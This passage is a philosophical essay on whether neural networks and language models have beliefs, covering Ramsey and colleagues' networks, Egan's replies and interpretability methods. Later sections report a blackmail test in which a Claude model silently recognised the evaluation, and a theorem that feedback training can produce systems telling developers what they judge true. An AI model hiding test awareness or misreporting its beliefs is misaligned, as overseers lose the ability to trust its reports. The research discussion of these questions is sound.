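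Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, traces the confusion to language. She distinguishes the skill of understanding other people from how we talk about them and from the theories philosophers build on that talk. Infants have some of the skill before they can speak. They notice which object someone keeps reaching for, and by about 12 months they expect people to take efficient routes to their goals. Psychologists can explain this by saying infants grasp a person's view of the situation as a whole, without dividing it into separate beliefs and desires. We divide it when we have to put what we understand into sentences.

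She compares talk of beliefs to talk of the weather. We say that branches break because it is windy, but we do not think an object called windiness breaks them. "Windy" stands for whatever moves the trees and chills our cheeks. Similarly, people say that someone acted because of a belief without assuming that the belief is a separate item in the person's head. If they thought of beliefs as objects, we would expect them to ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a subject, but they never do. She thinks that talk of what moths and language models believe works the same way, by pointing to whatever inner organization guides their behaviour. *The Non-Reificatory Approach to Belief* (2017), a book-length defence of a similar position, also argues that the everyday concept does not treat beliefs as things inside us.

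Posłajko accepts most of this, and agrees that people do not think of beliefs as solid objects. But he thinks people do see beliefs as states somehow stored in the mind until something activates them. Even if this picture comes from grammar, people still draw conclusions from it.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. Research on infants shows how people can understand one another without words, but not what adults assume when they use the word "belief". The grammar of "because" fits several theories of what they assume. Schwitzgebel suspects that the everyday concept of belief contains conflicting strands, some of which support Posłajko's view while others support a more superficial one. If so, we may be able to choose which strands to develop.

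Posłajko thinks we currently attribute beliefs both to identify the causes of people's actions and to show what reasons justified them. He proposes that we attribute them only for the second purpose. We would still say that Smith wiped Windows because he thought Linux was better, but only to make sense of what he did. To find out what made his fingers move, we would have to ask a neuroscientist.

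## Whether neural networks have room for separate beliefs

Fodor thought each of Smith's stored beliefs is a separate state in his head. Ryle, Dennett and Baker thought Smith could have many beliefs without a separate inner state for each. Neural networks make this disagreement more pressing, because a network can handle a set of facts correctly with no obvious part that stores just one of them. Ramsey and colleagues, including Stich, based their case against beliefs on networks of this kind, and built two small ones to show how the argument works. Stich had already sketched the idea in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on the work of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

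### What propositional modularity requires

Ramsey and colleagues thought that folk psychology assumes beliefs are organised in a certain way, which they called propositional modularity. On this view, a belief has a content, such as that dogs have fur. It is functionally discrete, which means that someone can gain or lose it while their other beliefs stay much the same. It also helps to cause other beliefs and behaviour, though it may do so on one occasion and not on another.

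Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This makes perfect sense, even though he could never have had that belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. It also makes sense to say that someone has long believed the keys are in the refrigerator, yet keeps searching the bedroom.

Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and either would have been a good enough reason to go. We assume that there is a fact about which desire moved her. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, though she would have gone to send e-mails if the assistant had been away.

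The same can happen in reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we normally assume that one of these answers is right.

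Many older psychological models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, for example, each claim has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one claim without changing the rest, and a search through the network may end without activating the node for a particular claim, such as the claim that cats have paws.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network, Network A, that seems to work differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connected to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, it had 68 weights and five biases, the constants that units add to their sums. Each claim had a code of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. For example, "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111.

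The training set consisted of ten true claims and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". An output close to 1 counted as "true" and an output close to 0 as "false". A training program adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true claim and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some claims outside the training set, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

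Network A therefore contains the information that dogs have fur, but no particular part of it seems to hold that information. Each output depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these also contributes to the outputs for many other claims.

An invented network with only three weights shows how this can happen. Each claim has a three-digit code. The network multiplies each digit by a weight and adds the results, and a total above 0.5 counts as "true". The weights start at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and then someone reduces the second to 0.1.

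| Claim | Code | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 1 1 0 | 0.9 (true) | 0.3 (false) |
| Fish have fins | 0 1 1 | 0.8 (true) | 0.2 (false) |
| Cats have gills | 1 0 1 | 0.3 (false) | 0.3 (false) |

Changing one number, the second weight, altered the answers to two unrelated questions. That weight helped to store both facts, but neither fact was stored in it alone.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, but added a seventeenth claim, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would mean adding one node. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new claim. The new claim may not have caused all of these differences, because two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same claims. That variation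 also supports the argument, because it means networks with the same information can look very different inside.

The two networks also raise a doubt about whether people who share a belief form a natural kind. Both networks could serve as models of someone who believes that dogs have fur, and so could any number of others trained on a few more or fewer claims. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these networks share no feature that someone could describe in terms of units and weights and use to make generalizations. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a kind, but someone studying the networks that model them would see a jumble. Fodor suggested this way of putting the point.

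According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when they learn the same task. The similarity is in how the patterns relate to one another, which can't be seen by looking at individual weights. This is evidence that networks with the same information can share something that supports generalizations, but not that they contain a separate state for each claim.

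### What follows if people are like these networks

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of a certain type give the best account of human belief and memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether they do, and did not claim that people are like Network A. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that human memory does not work like these networks. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor, a critic of connectionism, to welcome the argument for that reason.

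The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions:

1. **Distributed:** nobody can isolate the representation of a particular claim in the hidden units, weights or biases.
2. **Subsymbolic:** individual hidden units do not stand for anything in a straightforward way. The term comes from Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, who described networks whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use.
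3. **Meant as models of cognition:** researchers offer the network as an account of how a mind works, and not only of the machinery that carries out some other psychological process.

The argument depends on the condition about cognition because it works only if Network A and the psychology of belief are rival accounts. If Network A only shows how neurons might carry out a process that psychologists can also describe in terms of beliefs, it adds to the psychology of belief rather than competing with it, even if nobody can find a symbol in the network. A small network that sorts claims into true and false cannot show by itself that the two accounts are rivals.

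Some critics thought that such networks could never be serious models of memory. Dennett, for example, doubted that anyone could train one on thousands of claims, but that doubt looks much weaker now that language models can answer questions on almost any subject. A better objection is that people can learn one fact at a time. Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A has to be retrained to add a claim. Ramsey and colleagues replied that if their networks turned out to be bad models, they would "win by default", because a conditional with a false first part is true. The logic is correct, but it doesn't help an eliminativist, who also needs the first part to be true.

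### Three places to look for beliefs in a network

Other critics accepted the networks as models but thought they might contain separate beliefs. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across many memory addresses. Anyone inspecting the memory would struggle to locate the sentence, but someone who understood the system could erase it without changing any other. A neural network might store claims in a similarly hidden way.

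Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code, and that their own argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered one. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely as well as possible. That was reasonable in 1990, but it leaves the argument open to later evidence, and researchers have since developed ways to read and edit facts in much larger networks. To satisfy propositional modularity, a hidden code would have to let someone remove one claim without disturbing the others. It would also have to let one claim affect an outcome while another plays no part, and evidence for the first ability is not yet evidence for this one.

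Another suggestion was that the beliefs are activation patterns. When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a point in a space of the kind Churchland described. Each claim has its own point, so perhaps the belief that dogs have fur is the state of being at that point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people hold beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but have probably not thought about it today. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and Network A has only one pattern at a time, whereas people have an enormous number of beliefs at once.

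Perhaps, then, a long-standing belief is a disposition to produce a pattern. Even while Network A is processing another claim, or none, it is disposed to reach the point for "Dogs have fur" if it receives that claim's code. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but objected that they cannot act separately. When the network responds to one claim, it is also disposed to respond in certain ways to others, and there is no obvious sense in which those other dispositions did or did not contribute to the response. If Clouseau's brain worked like this, we could not say that he used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel.

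The objection works against someone who thinks each disposition is a separate inner cause. Schwitzgebel and Baker do not think so, and they can accept everything Ramsey and colleagues discovered about Network A. They still need to explain the difference between reasoning from the hotel and reasoning from the train. They could say it consists in further dispositions, such as whether Clouseau would withdraw the accusation if he learned that the train was running. If he would accuse the butler either way, there may be no answer to which belief he used. The common-sense assumption that there always is one would then be wrong, but that seems to be a mistake about beliefs, like Ptolemy's about the planets, rather than a reason to deny that Clouseau has any.

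### Whether separate beliefs need separate parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that people assume something like propositional modularity, but adds that beliefs rarely come and go strictly one at a time, since a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She denies that a separate belief requires a separate part of the network. Ramsey and colleagues argued that because no identifiable part of Network A represents a particular claim, the representation of that claim has no effects. Egan points out that this follows only if a representation spread across many units cannot cause anything, and they gave no argument for that.

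She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease even if its chemical structure has no special place in the laws of chemistry. This is not the best example, because the cause is discrete: a change to a single letter of DNA at a known position. Temperature and pressure illustrate her point better. Both depend on the motion of the same molecules in a tyre's air, but the tyre may burst because of the pressure and warm someone's hand because of the temperature.

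Physicists can change the pressure of a gas while keeping its temperature the same. For the comparison to work, it must also be possible to change what a network represents about one claim without changing what it represents about the others. The invented network with three weights shows that this is possible. If the first weight goes from 0.2 to −0.3 and the others keep their original values, the score for "Dogs have fur" falls to 0.4, which counts as false. "Fish have fins" still counts as true and "Cats have gills" as false. But the fact about dogs was not stored in the first weight, because the second weight contributed more to the original score.

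Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, describe a more ambitious counterexample, a network meant to show that one representation can be active while others encoded in the same units and connections are not. It succeeds only if the features that act separately are truly distributed, which a defender of the original argument could dispute. Forster and Saidel conclude that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limits.

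Removing one belief is easier than showing that one was active and another idle. Alice wanted to send e-mails and to see her assistant, and either desire alone would have been enough to take her to her office. Deleting one of them from a model of Alice would therefore not reveal which one moved her. We would have to trace how she reached her decision, and if both desires involve the same weights, it is not obvious what to look for. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer.

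Egan suggests an answer, which is that long-standing beliefs and active ones need not have the same explanation. The weights and the network's learning history might explain what someone believes over the years, while the current activations explain which belief is active. Before concluding that the butler was lying, a network that reasons in several steps could produce a pattern representing the broken-down train and none representing the closed hotel. Network A has little room for this because it has only one hidden layer between the claim and the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that networks of this type are too weak to explain even short-term memory and therefore cannot show that a network capable of human thought would lack beliefs.

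The philosopher Martin Davies reached a conclusion similar to Ramsey and colleagues' by thinking about concepts. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and infers the same about Elmer, seems to use a single ability twice. Davies argued that common sense requires one inner state behind both inferences, and that distributed networks may not have one. In an example from Smolensky, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another, but no part is exactly the same in all of them. Egan replies that common sense requires only the ability, and that how it works is for scientists to find out.

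On her view, people think of beliefs as inner causes but have no opinion about how the brain produces them. She cites research suggesting that children attribute beliefs competently by age six or seven, yet there is no evidence that they have views about separate structures in the brain. She does not go as far as the superficialists, because she thinks a believer's own inner states must cause its behaviour. If Martians controlled a robot's limbs and speech remotely, it would not be a believer, however human its behaviour.

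The philosopher Andy Clark went further than Egan, arguing that common sense is not committed to beliefs being straightforward causes either. Reviewing Clark's book, Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that philosophers on all sides, including himself, had been making claims about what ordinary people assume without doing the experiments. This is a fair criticism of the 1990 argument too, since the examples of Henry, Alice and Clouseau rely on the reader's sense of what is natural to say. But it does not affect Egan's main objection, which is that even if everyone assumes beliefs can act separately, it does not follow that each needs its own piece of the brain.

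Frankish, in *Propositional modularity*, defends the assumption itself as part of a theory that people can form some beliefs actively, using language. This suggests another way beliefs could be separate. For example, however the neural network in their brain works, someone who writes down two premises can cross out one and keep the other.

### Which conditions language models meet

Language models are distributed in a loose sense, since the same weights help with many subjects. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that neural networks in general represent things by patterns of activation across many units and have no built-in mechanism for handling separate symbols. But Ramsey and colleagues had a stricter condition, that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular claim. Researchers have to study a trained language model to find out whether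 it meets that condition.

Many individual units in a language model meet the subsymbolic condition, since they often have no simple meaning. Patterns across units could still be symbols. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on short computer programs in which one variable takes its value from another. It learned a general method for following chains of these assignments, which did not depend on the particular variables or values. Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether such networks amount to a classical symbol system of the kind Fodor had in mind. If they do, a network could have sentence-like states even though its individual units look no more meaningful than those of Network A.

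Language models mostly do not meet the condition about cognition, because engineers build them to be useful and usually not to explain how people think. Millière and Buckner note that these models learn from tokenized text and code instead of speech, and from far more words than any child encounters. So finding no separate beliefs in any language model would not show that Smith has none.

When the question is about the model's own beliefs, its resemblance to a human being no longer matters, because the network itself produces the assistant's recommendations of Linux. It still matters whether a description of the network's units and weights competes with a description of its beliefs or explains how it comes to have them. Ramsey and colleagues would need the two descriptions to compete, whereas Egan would expect them to be compatible.

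Language models also have more room than Network A for beliefs to act separately. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in a model's activations. Activations are too short-lived to be the model's standing beliefs, but the model produces them for every token in a conversation and at every layer, so it could represent several facts at once and use some of them in intermediate steps.

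Suppose a student with an old laptop and little money asks an AI assistant for advice, and it recommends Linux. At other times it has correctly said that Linux is free and that some versions run well on old machines. Either fact could support the recommendation. If the assistant writes out its reasoning, we can check which fact it mentions, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. To show that the assistant used one fact and not the other, researchers would have to find a state inside the network that represents that fact and show that it affected this recommendation.

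## What has been found inside language models

Suppose an assistant recommends Linux to a student, and a representationalist wants to know whether the assistant believes that Linux is free. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, have ways of looking for a state that represents Linux as free and functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs, such as offering bets, work badly for a language model, which cannot collect winnings. But researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the model again from exactly the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain.

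### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a network's activations and predicts something about the text the network is processing. The probe does not see the text itself. Researchers train it on examples for which they know the right answer, and then test it on new ones. Here is an invented example with a layer of only two units:

| Claim | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
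|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is in Poland | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Lima is in Peru | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Oslo is in Kenya | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Cairo is in Japan | 6 | 8 | −2 |

No cut-off on either unit alone separates the true claims from the false ones. But the difference between the units is positive for both true claims and negative for both false ones, so a probe that learned this difference would classify all four correctly. If we plot the activations as points, the difference corresponds to a direction along which the true claims lie further than the false ones.

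Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. The model was given only lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, with no rules and no picture of the board, and it learned to continue them with legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers' probes used the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

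This does not yet show that the model keeps track of the board. Its activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that probes detect correlations rather than causes, and counts this among the field's unsolved problems.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. In the invented example, they could lower unit 1 by 3 and raise unit 2 by 3 in the state for "Warsaw is in Poland". The activations go from (5, 2) to (2, 5), so the difference goes from 3 to −3 while the sum stays at 7. If the model's answer changes from true to false, the model was using the difference. If the answer stays the same, the probe had found information that the model does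 not use.

When Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of a square, the model began to predict moves that fitted the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. Similar experiments work on ordinary language. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

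### Four conditions for a belief

A state that keeps track of a board square or a plural is a representation, but that does not make it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: it treats a claim and its negation as opposites, handles combinations of claims consistently, and stays the same when someone rephrases a claim.
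3. Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on it, as a believer would, in producing its output.

Early attempts to find beliefs show that a probe can be accurate without having found them. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones very well. But their statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers have to train probes on settled claims, and most settled truths are also widely believed and easy to verify online.

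Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to rely on coherence instead. They looked for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1. If "Lima is in Peru" gets 0.9, "Lima is not in Peru" should get about 0.1. This method needs no list of right answers, since one of the two statements must be true. But what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so coherence does not identify what the model itself takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

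Later work explains some of these failures and gives mixed evidence on uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found clear directions for truth in large enough models, but the direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe research by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that found two directions. Along the first, general direction, truths differ from falsehoods in the same way whether or not they contain a negation, while along the second the difference is reversed for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two. If it uses the second direction, it will label negated truths as false and negated falsehoods as true, and if it mixes the two equally, it will do no better than chance on negated statements. The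 general direction also worked on new topics, as uniformity requires.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the candidate direction. They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and found that shifting the activations along that direction could change the answer. This is causal evidence, but the task was to judge truth, and a belief should also have effects when nobody asks about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, the state would be guiding its advice as well as its judgments of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein thought nobody yet had a comprehensive test of this kind, because researchers did not know how a model combines such states with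 everything else that affects its output.

A representationalist need not accept all four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is partly for our convenience, since we could hardly find beliefs that took a different form in every subject. A model might represent truth one way in geography and another in arithmetic, and still have beliefs about both. But uniformity would be very useful for finding out whether the assistant believes that Linux is the best operating system. Because that claim has no agreed answer, researchers would have to train a probe on other claims and have good reason to think that it also works on this one.

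### Editing single facts

A truth direction concerns what a model does with a claim while processing it, but a standing belief, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, would have to involve the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for such facts with a method called causal tracing. They recorded a model's activations as it completed a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in". Then they scrambled the input for the tower's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Paris", and restored the original activations a few at a time. Activations that brought "Paris" back must have carried the fact, and the important ones were in the middle layers. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* adds that researchers can edit a model so that it gives the tower's location as Rome.

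A successful edit does not show that the model had stored the fact in the weights the researchers changed. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues showed that the results of causal tracing were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. This would make sense if tracing finds where information passes on its way to the output, while an edit works if it changes that information anywhere along the way.

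### Features and chains of reasoning

Other researchers looked for concepts instead of whole facts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of how a network could encode them. Units 1 and 2 active together might mean *cat*, units 1 and 3 *chair*, and units 2 and 3 *bread*. No unit means anything alone, but someone who knows the code can read the combinations. Researchers call such combinations features. To find them, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. In 2024, this method produced over 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for sycophancy.

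The features were less consistent and less specific than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams got different lists of features from the same model, and that a feature for *God* might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how the model's features affect one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". Goldstein and Levinstein cite this research as evidence that the model reasons in several steps by combining facts it has stored separately.

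Anthropic's researchers also found that many of the same features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. The company's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, calls this a sign of a "language of thought". But Fodor's theory of that name also requires the concepts to combine by rules.

More recent methods also aim to recover the steps between question and answer. The "Jacobian lens" identifies concepts at a model's intermediate layers by measuring, roughly, how small changes in the activations there would affect later processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

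### Translating activations into text

An ordinary probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for. Newer tools produce whole sentences. For example, *LatentQA* describes a language model that learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. To train it, researchers had to prepare examples that paired activations with questions and answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need such examples. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so the researchers judge a description by how accurate the reconstruction is, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*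 explains, and train both copies to make it more accurate. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

They used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool's measure of test recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while test recognition in the model's written output stayed near zero in most of them.

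Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these as cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was evaluating it. The results are good evidence that the activations contained information about testing that was missing from the written reasoning, especially since the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. They are weaker evidence of belief, because training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a sentence about a test might do that even if the model was only representing the possibility of one. To show that the state was a belief, researchers would also have to show that it affected the model's behavior as a belief would.

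Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Tools that translate activations into text have become more important to Anthropic as a result. It already uses them to monitor its models, but the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Evidence about what models believe is therefore likely to come from particular cases for some time, without a complete theory of the mechanism behind them.

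### Whether the states represent anything

Horowitz would object that a state can cause behaviour in the right way without meaning anything. Goldstein and Levinstein address this problem by arguing that language models meet the conditions of each of the main theories of representation.

Some theories require inner states to carry information about the world. Probes provide evidence of this in Othello-GPT and in Llama-2 models, whose activations carry information about where places are and when events happened. Fodor also required representations to have causal powers and to take part in something like ordinary reasoning. The interventions are evidence of causal powers. As evidence of reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It first memorised examples, then developed a general method that placed the numbers on a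 circle and added them there.

Other theories require the relations between representations to match the relations between the things they represent, as on a map. After seeing a few examples that linked words for reds to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could give the right sort of codes for blues, which suggests that the relations between its colour concepts matched those between the colours. Finally, theories based on biological function require a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides one, because it keeps weights that reduce error much as natural selection keeps traits that help survival. They think it does not matter that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

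A common objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with what the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. They argue that when one person describes a new catapult, the octopus cannot know what the words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats affect a model's activations indirectly, because cats cause people to write about them and that writing affects the model. A capable octopus could also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many current models also take in images.

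This is a good answer to the claim that text can never give a system representations. The positive case is less complete, because a representationalist needs a single state that meets all the conditions of a theory, and the experiments concern different states in different models. The evidence about causes comes largely from Othello-GPT, and the evidence about colour comes from GPT-3. Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence against representations. Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules, and some models that had learned that A is B could not answer questions that required knowing that B is A. Fodor would not expect such a gap in a system with a language of thought. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations, but not that these are already beliefs, which would also depend on how the models are disposed to act.

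### Chalmers's thought logs

Representing something is different from believing it. A model that represents a war might believe that a war is happening, want one to happen, or be writing a novel about one. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the attempt to find a system's attitudes, and not just its concepts, propositional interpretability. Its main goal is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's important attitudes. A log for a chess program might contain its goal of winning, its 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, its goal of making that move, and the move itself.

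The idea develops a thought experiment by David Lewis, who imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers replaces the facts about Karl's body with facts about a network's design, weights, activations and behaviour. He uses two principles to get from these facts to what the network's states represent. A state may represent whatever it reliably correlates with, or whatever would make sense of how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on correlation, and causal tracing relies mainly on use. Chalmers thinks neither these methods nor sparse autoencoders come close to producing a full log. No log could be complete, since a system might have infinitely many attitudes, but it could record those active at a given moment.

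Chalmers is looking for states that work like beliefs and desires, whether or not they are mental, and he does not require the system to be conscious. The tools that translate activations into text advance his project because they produce sentences, while earlier tools produced single concepts. But a sentence such as "this is a test" does not show whether the system judges it to be true, suspects it or is only considering it, and a thought log is supposed to add that information.

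### Whether inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that evidence from inside a model is too fragile to show that the model has beliefs unless researchers also study how it behaves in many different settings. One problem is that the results depend on which concepts researchers look for. Probes on Othello-GPT gave very different results when researchers labeled the squares "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, than when they labeled them black and white. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead be detecting what experts widely believe.

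Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes cannot distinguish believing from accepting. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while preparing the case, without believing it. An acceptance can affect what a model writes, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does, using tools like probes as part of a wider study.

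A representationalist can agree with much of this. On Fodor's theory, a state counts as a belief partly because of what it causes, so researchers need to know how it responds to changes in stakes. They can also look inside the model while they vary its situation. If a state marks "Linux is free" as true both in idle conversation and when a user is about to spend money, and changes only when someone presents a price list, it looks much more like a belief than an acceptance.

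Behaviour also has limits as evidence. In the blackmail test, the model's activations contained information about testing that nothing it wrote revealed. Friedman and Duede make a strong case against attributing beliefs to a model just because a probe did well on one set of sentences, and the failure of probes on negated sentences had already shown how unreliable that inference can be. But they give no reason to think that belief consists in the behaviour. A representationalist can use their tests and still hold that the inner state is the belief.

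### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Instead of searching for a model's beliefs, researchers could train it to report them. However, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is always correct.

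In their example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers cannot observe the sunshine, so they reward the answers about it that they judge to be true. An honest system would give its own best guess, but another system might predict which answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Suppose the developers infer sunshine from warmth, and a broken thermometer reads too high on a cloudy day. If both systems detect the fault and the developers do not, the honest system will answer that it is cloudy, and the other will answer that it is sunny.

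The proof represents an agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what in its environment. It also assumes that, among "robustly capable" agents (those that would do as well as possible on the training objective however the environment changed), the training method does not favour any over the others. The theorem does not show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely, because real training might favour them. It also does not cover training methods that use a model's activations. It is not evidence that language models have beliefs, because it assumes that the agent has them.

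Representationalists can take the result as a reason to look inside. But it does not favour their theory over dispositionalism, because the two weather systems have different dispositions, even though training never puts them in a situation where the difference would show.

### Whether models contain a discrete code

Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument would be seriously weakened if networks had a hidden code for separate claims, where each claim could be gained, lost or have effects independently of the others. Nobody has found a complete code of this kind in a language model. Many claims share a truth direction, so it can mark a claim as true but cannot store the claim itself. Features mostly stand for concepts rather than whole claims. Edits can change a single fact, but Chalmers considers the method fragile and dependent on the prompt's wording, and a successful edit does not show where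 the fact was stored.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are much tidier than researchers had thought. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation) had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but some of the excitement about it excessive. If the estimate is right, many units have a fairly simple meaning, contrary to one condition of the 1990 argument. But a unit that stands for Linux still does not represent Linux as free.

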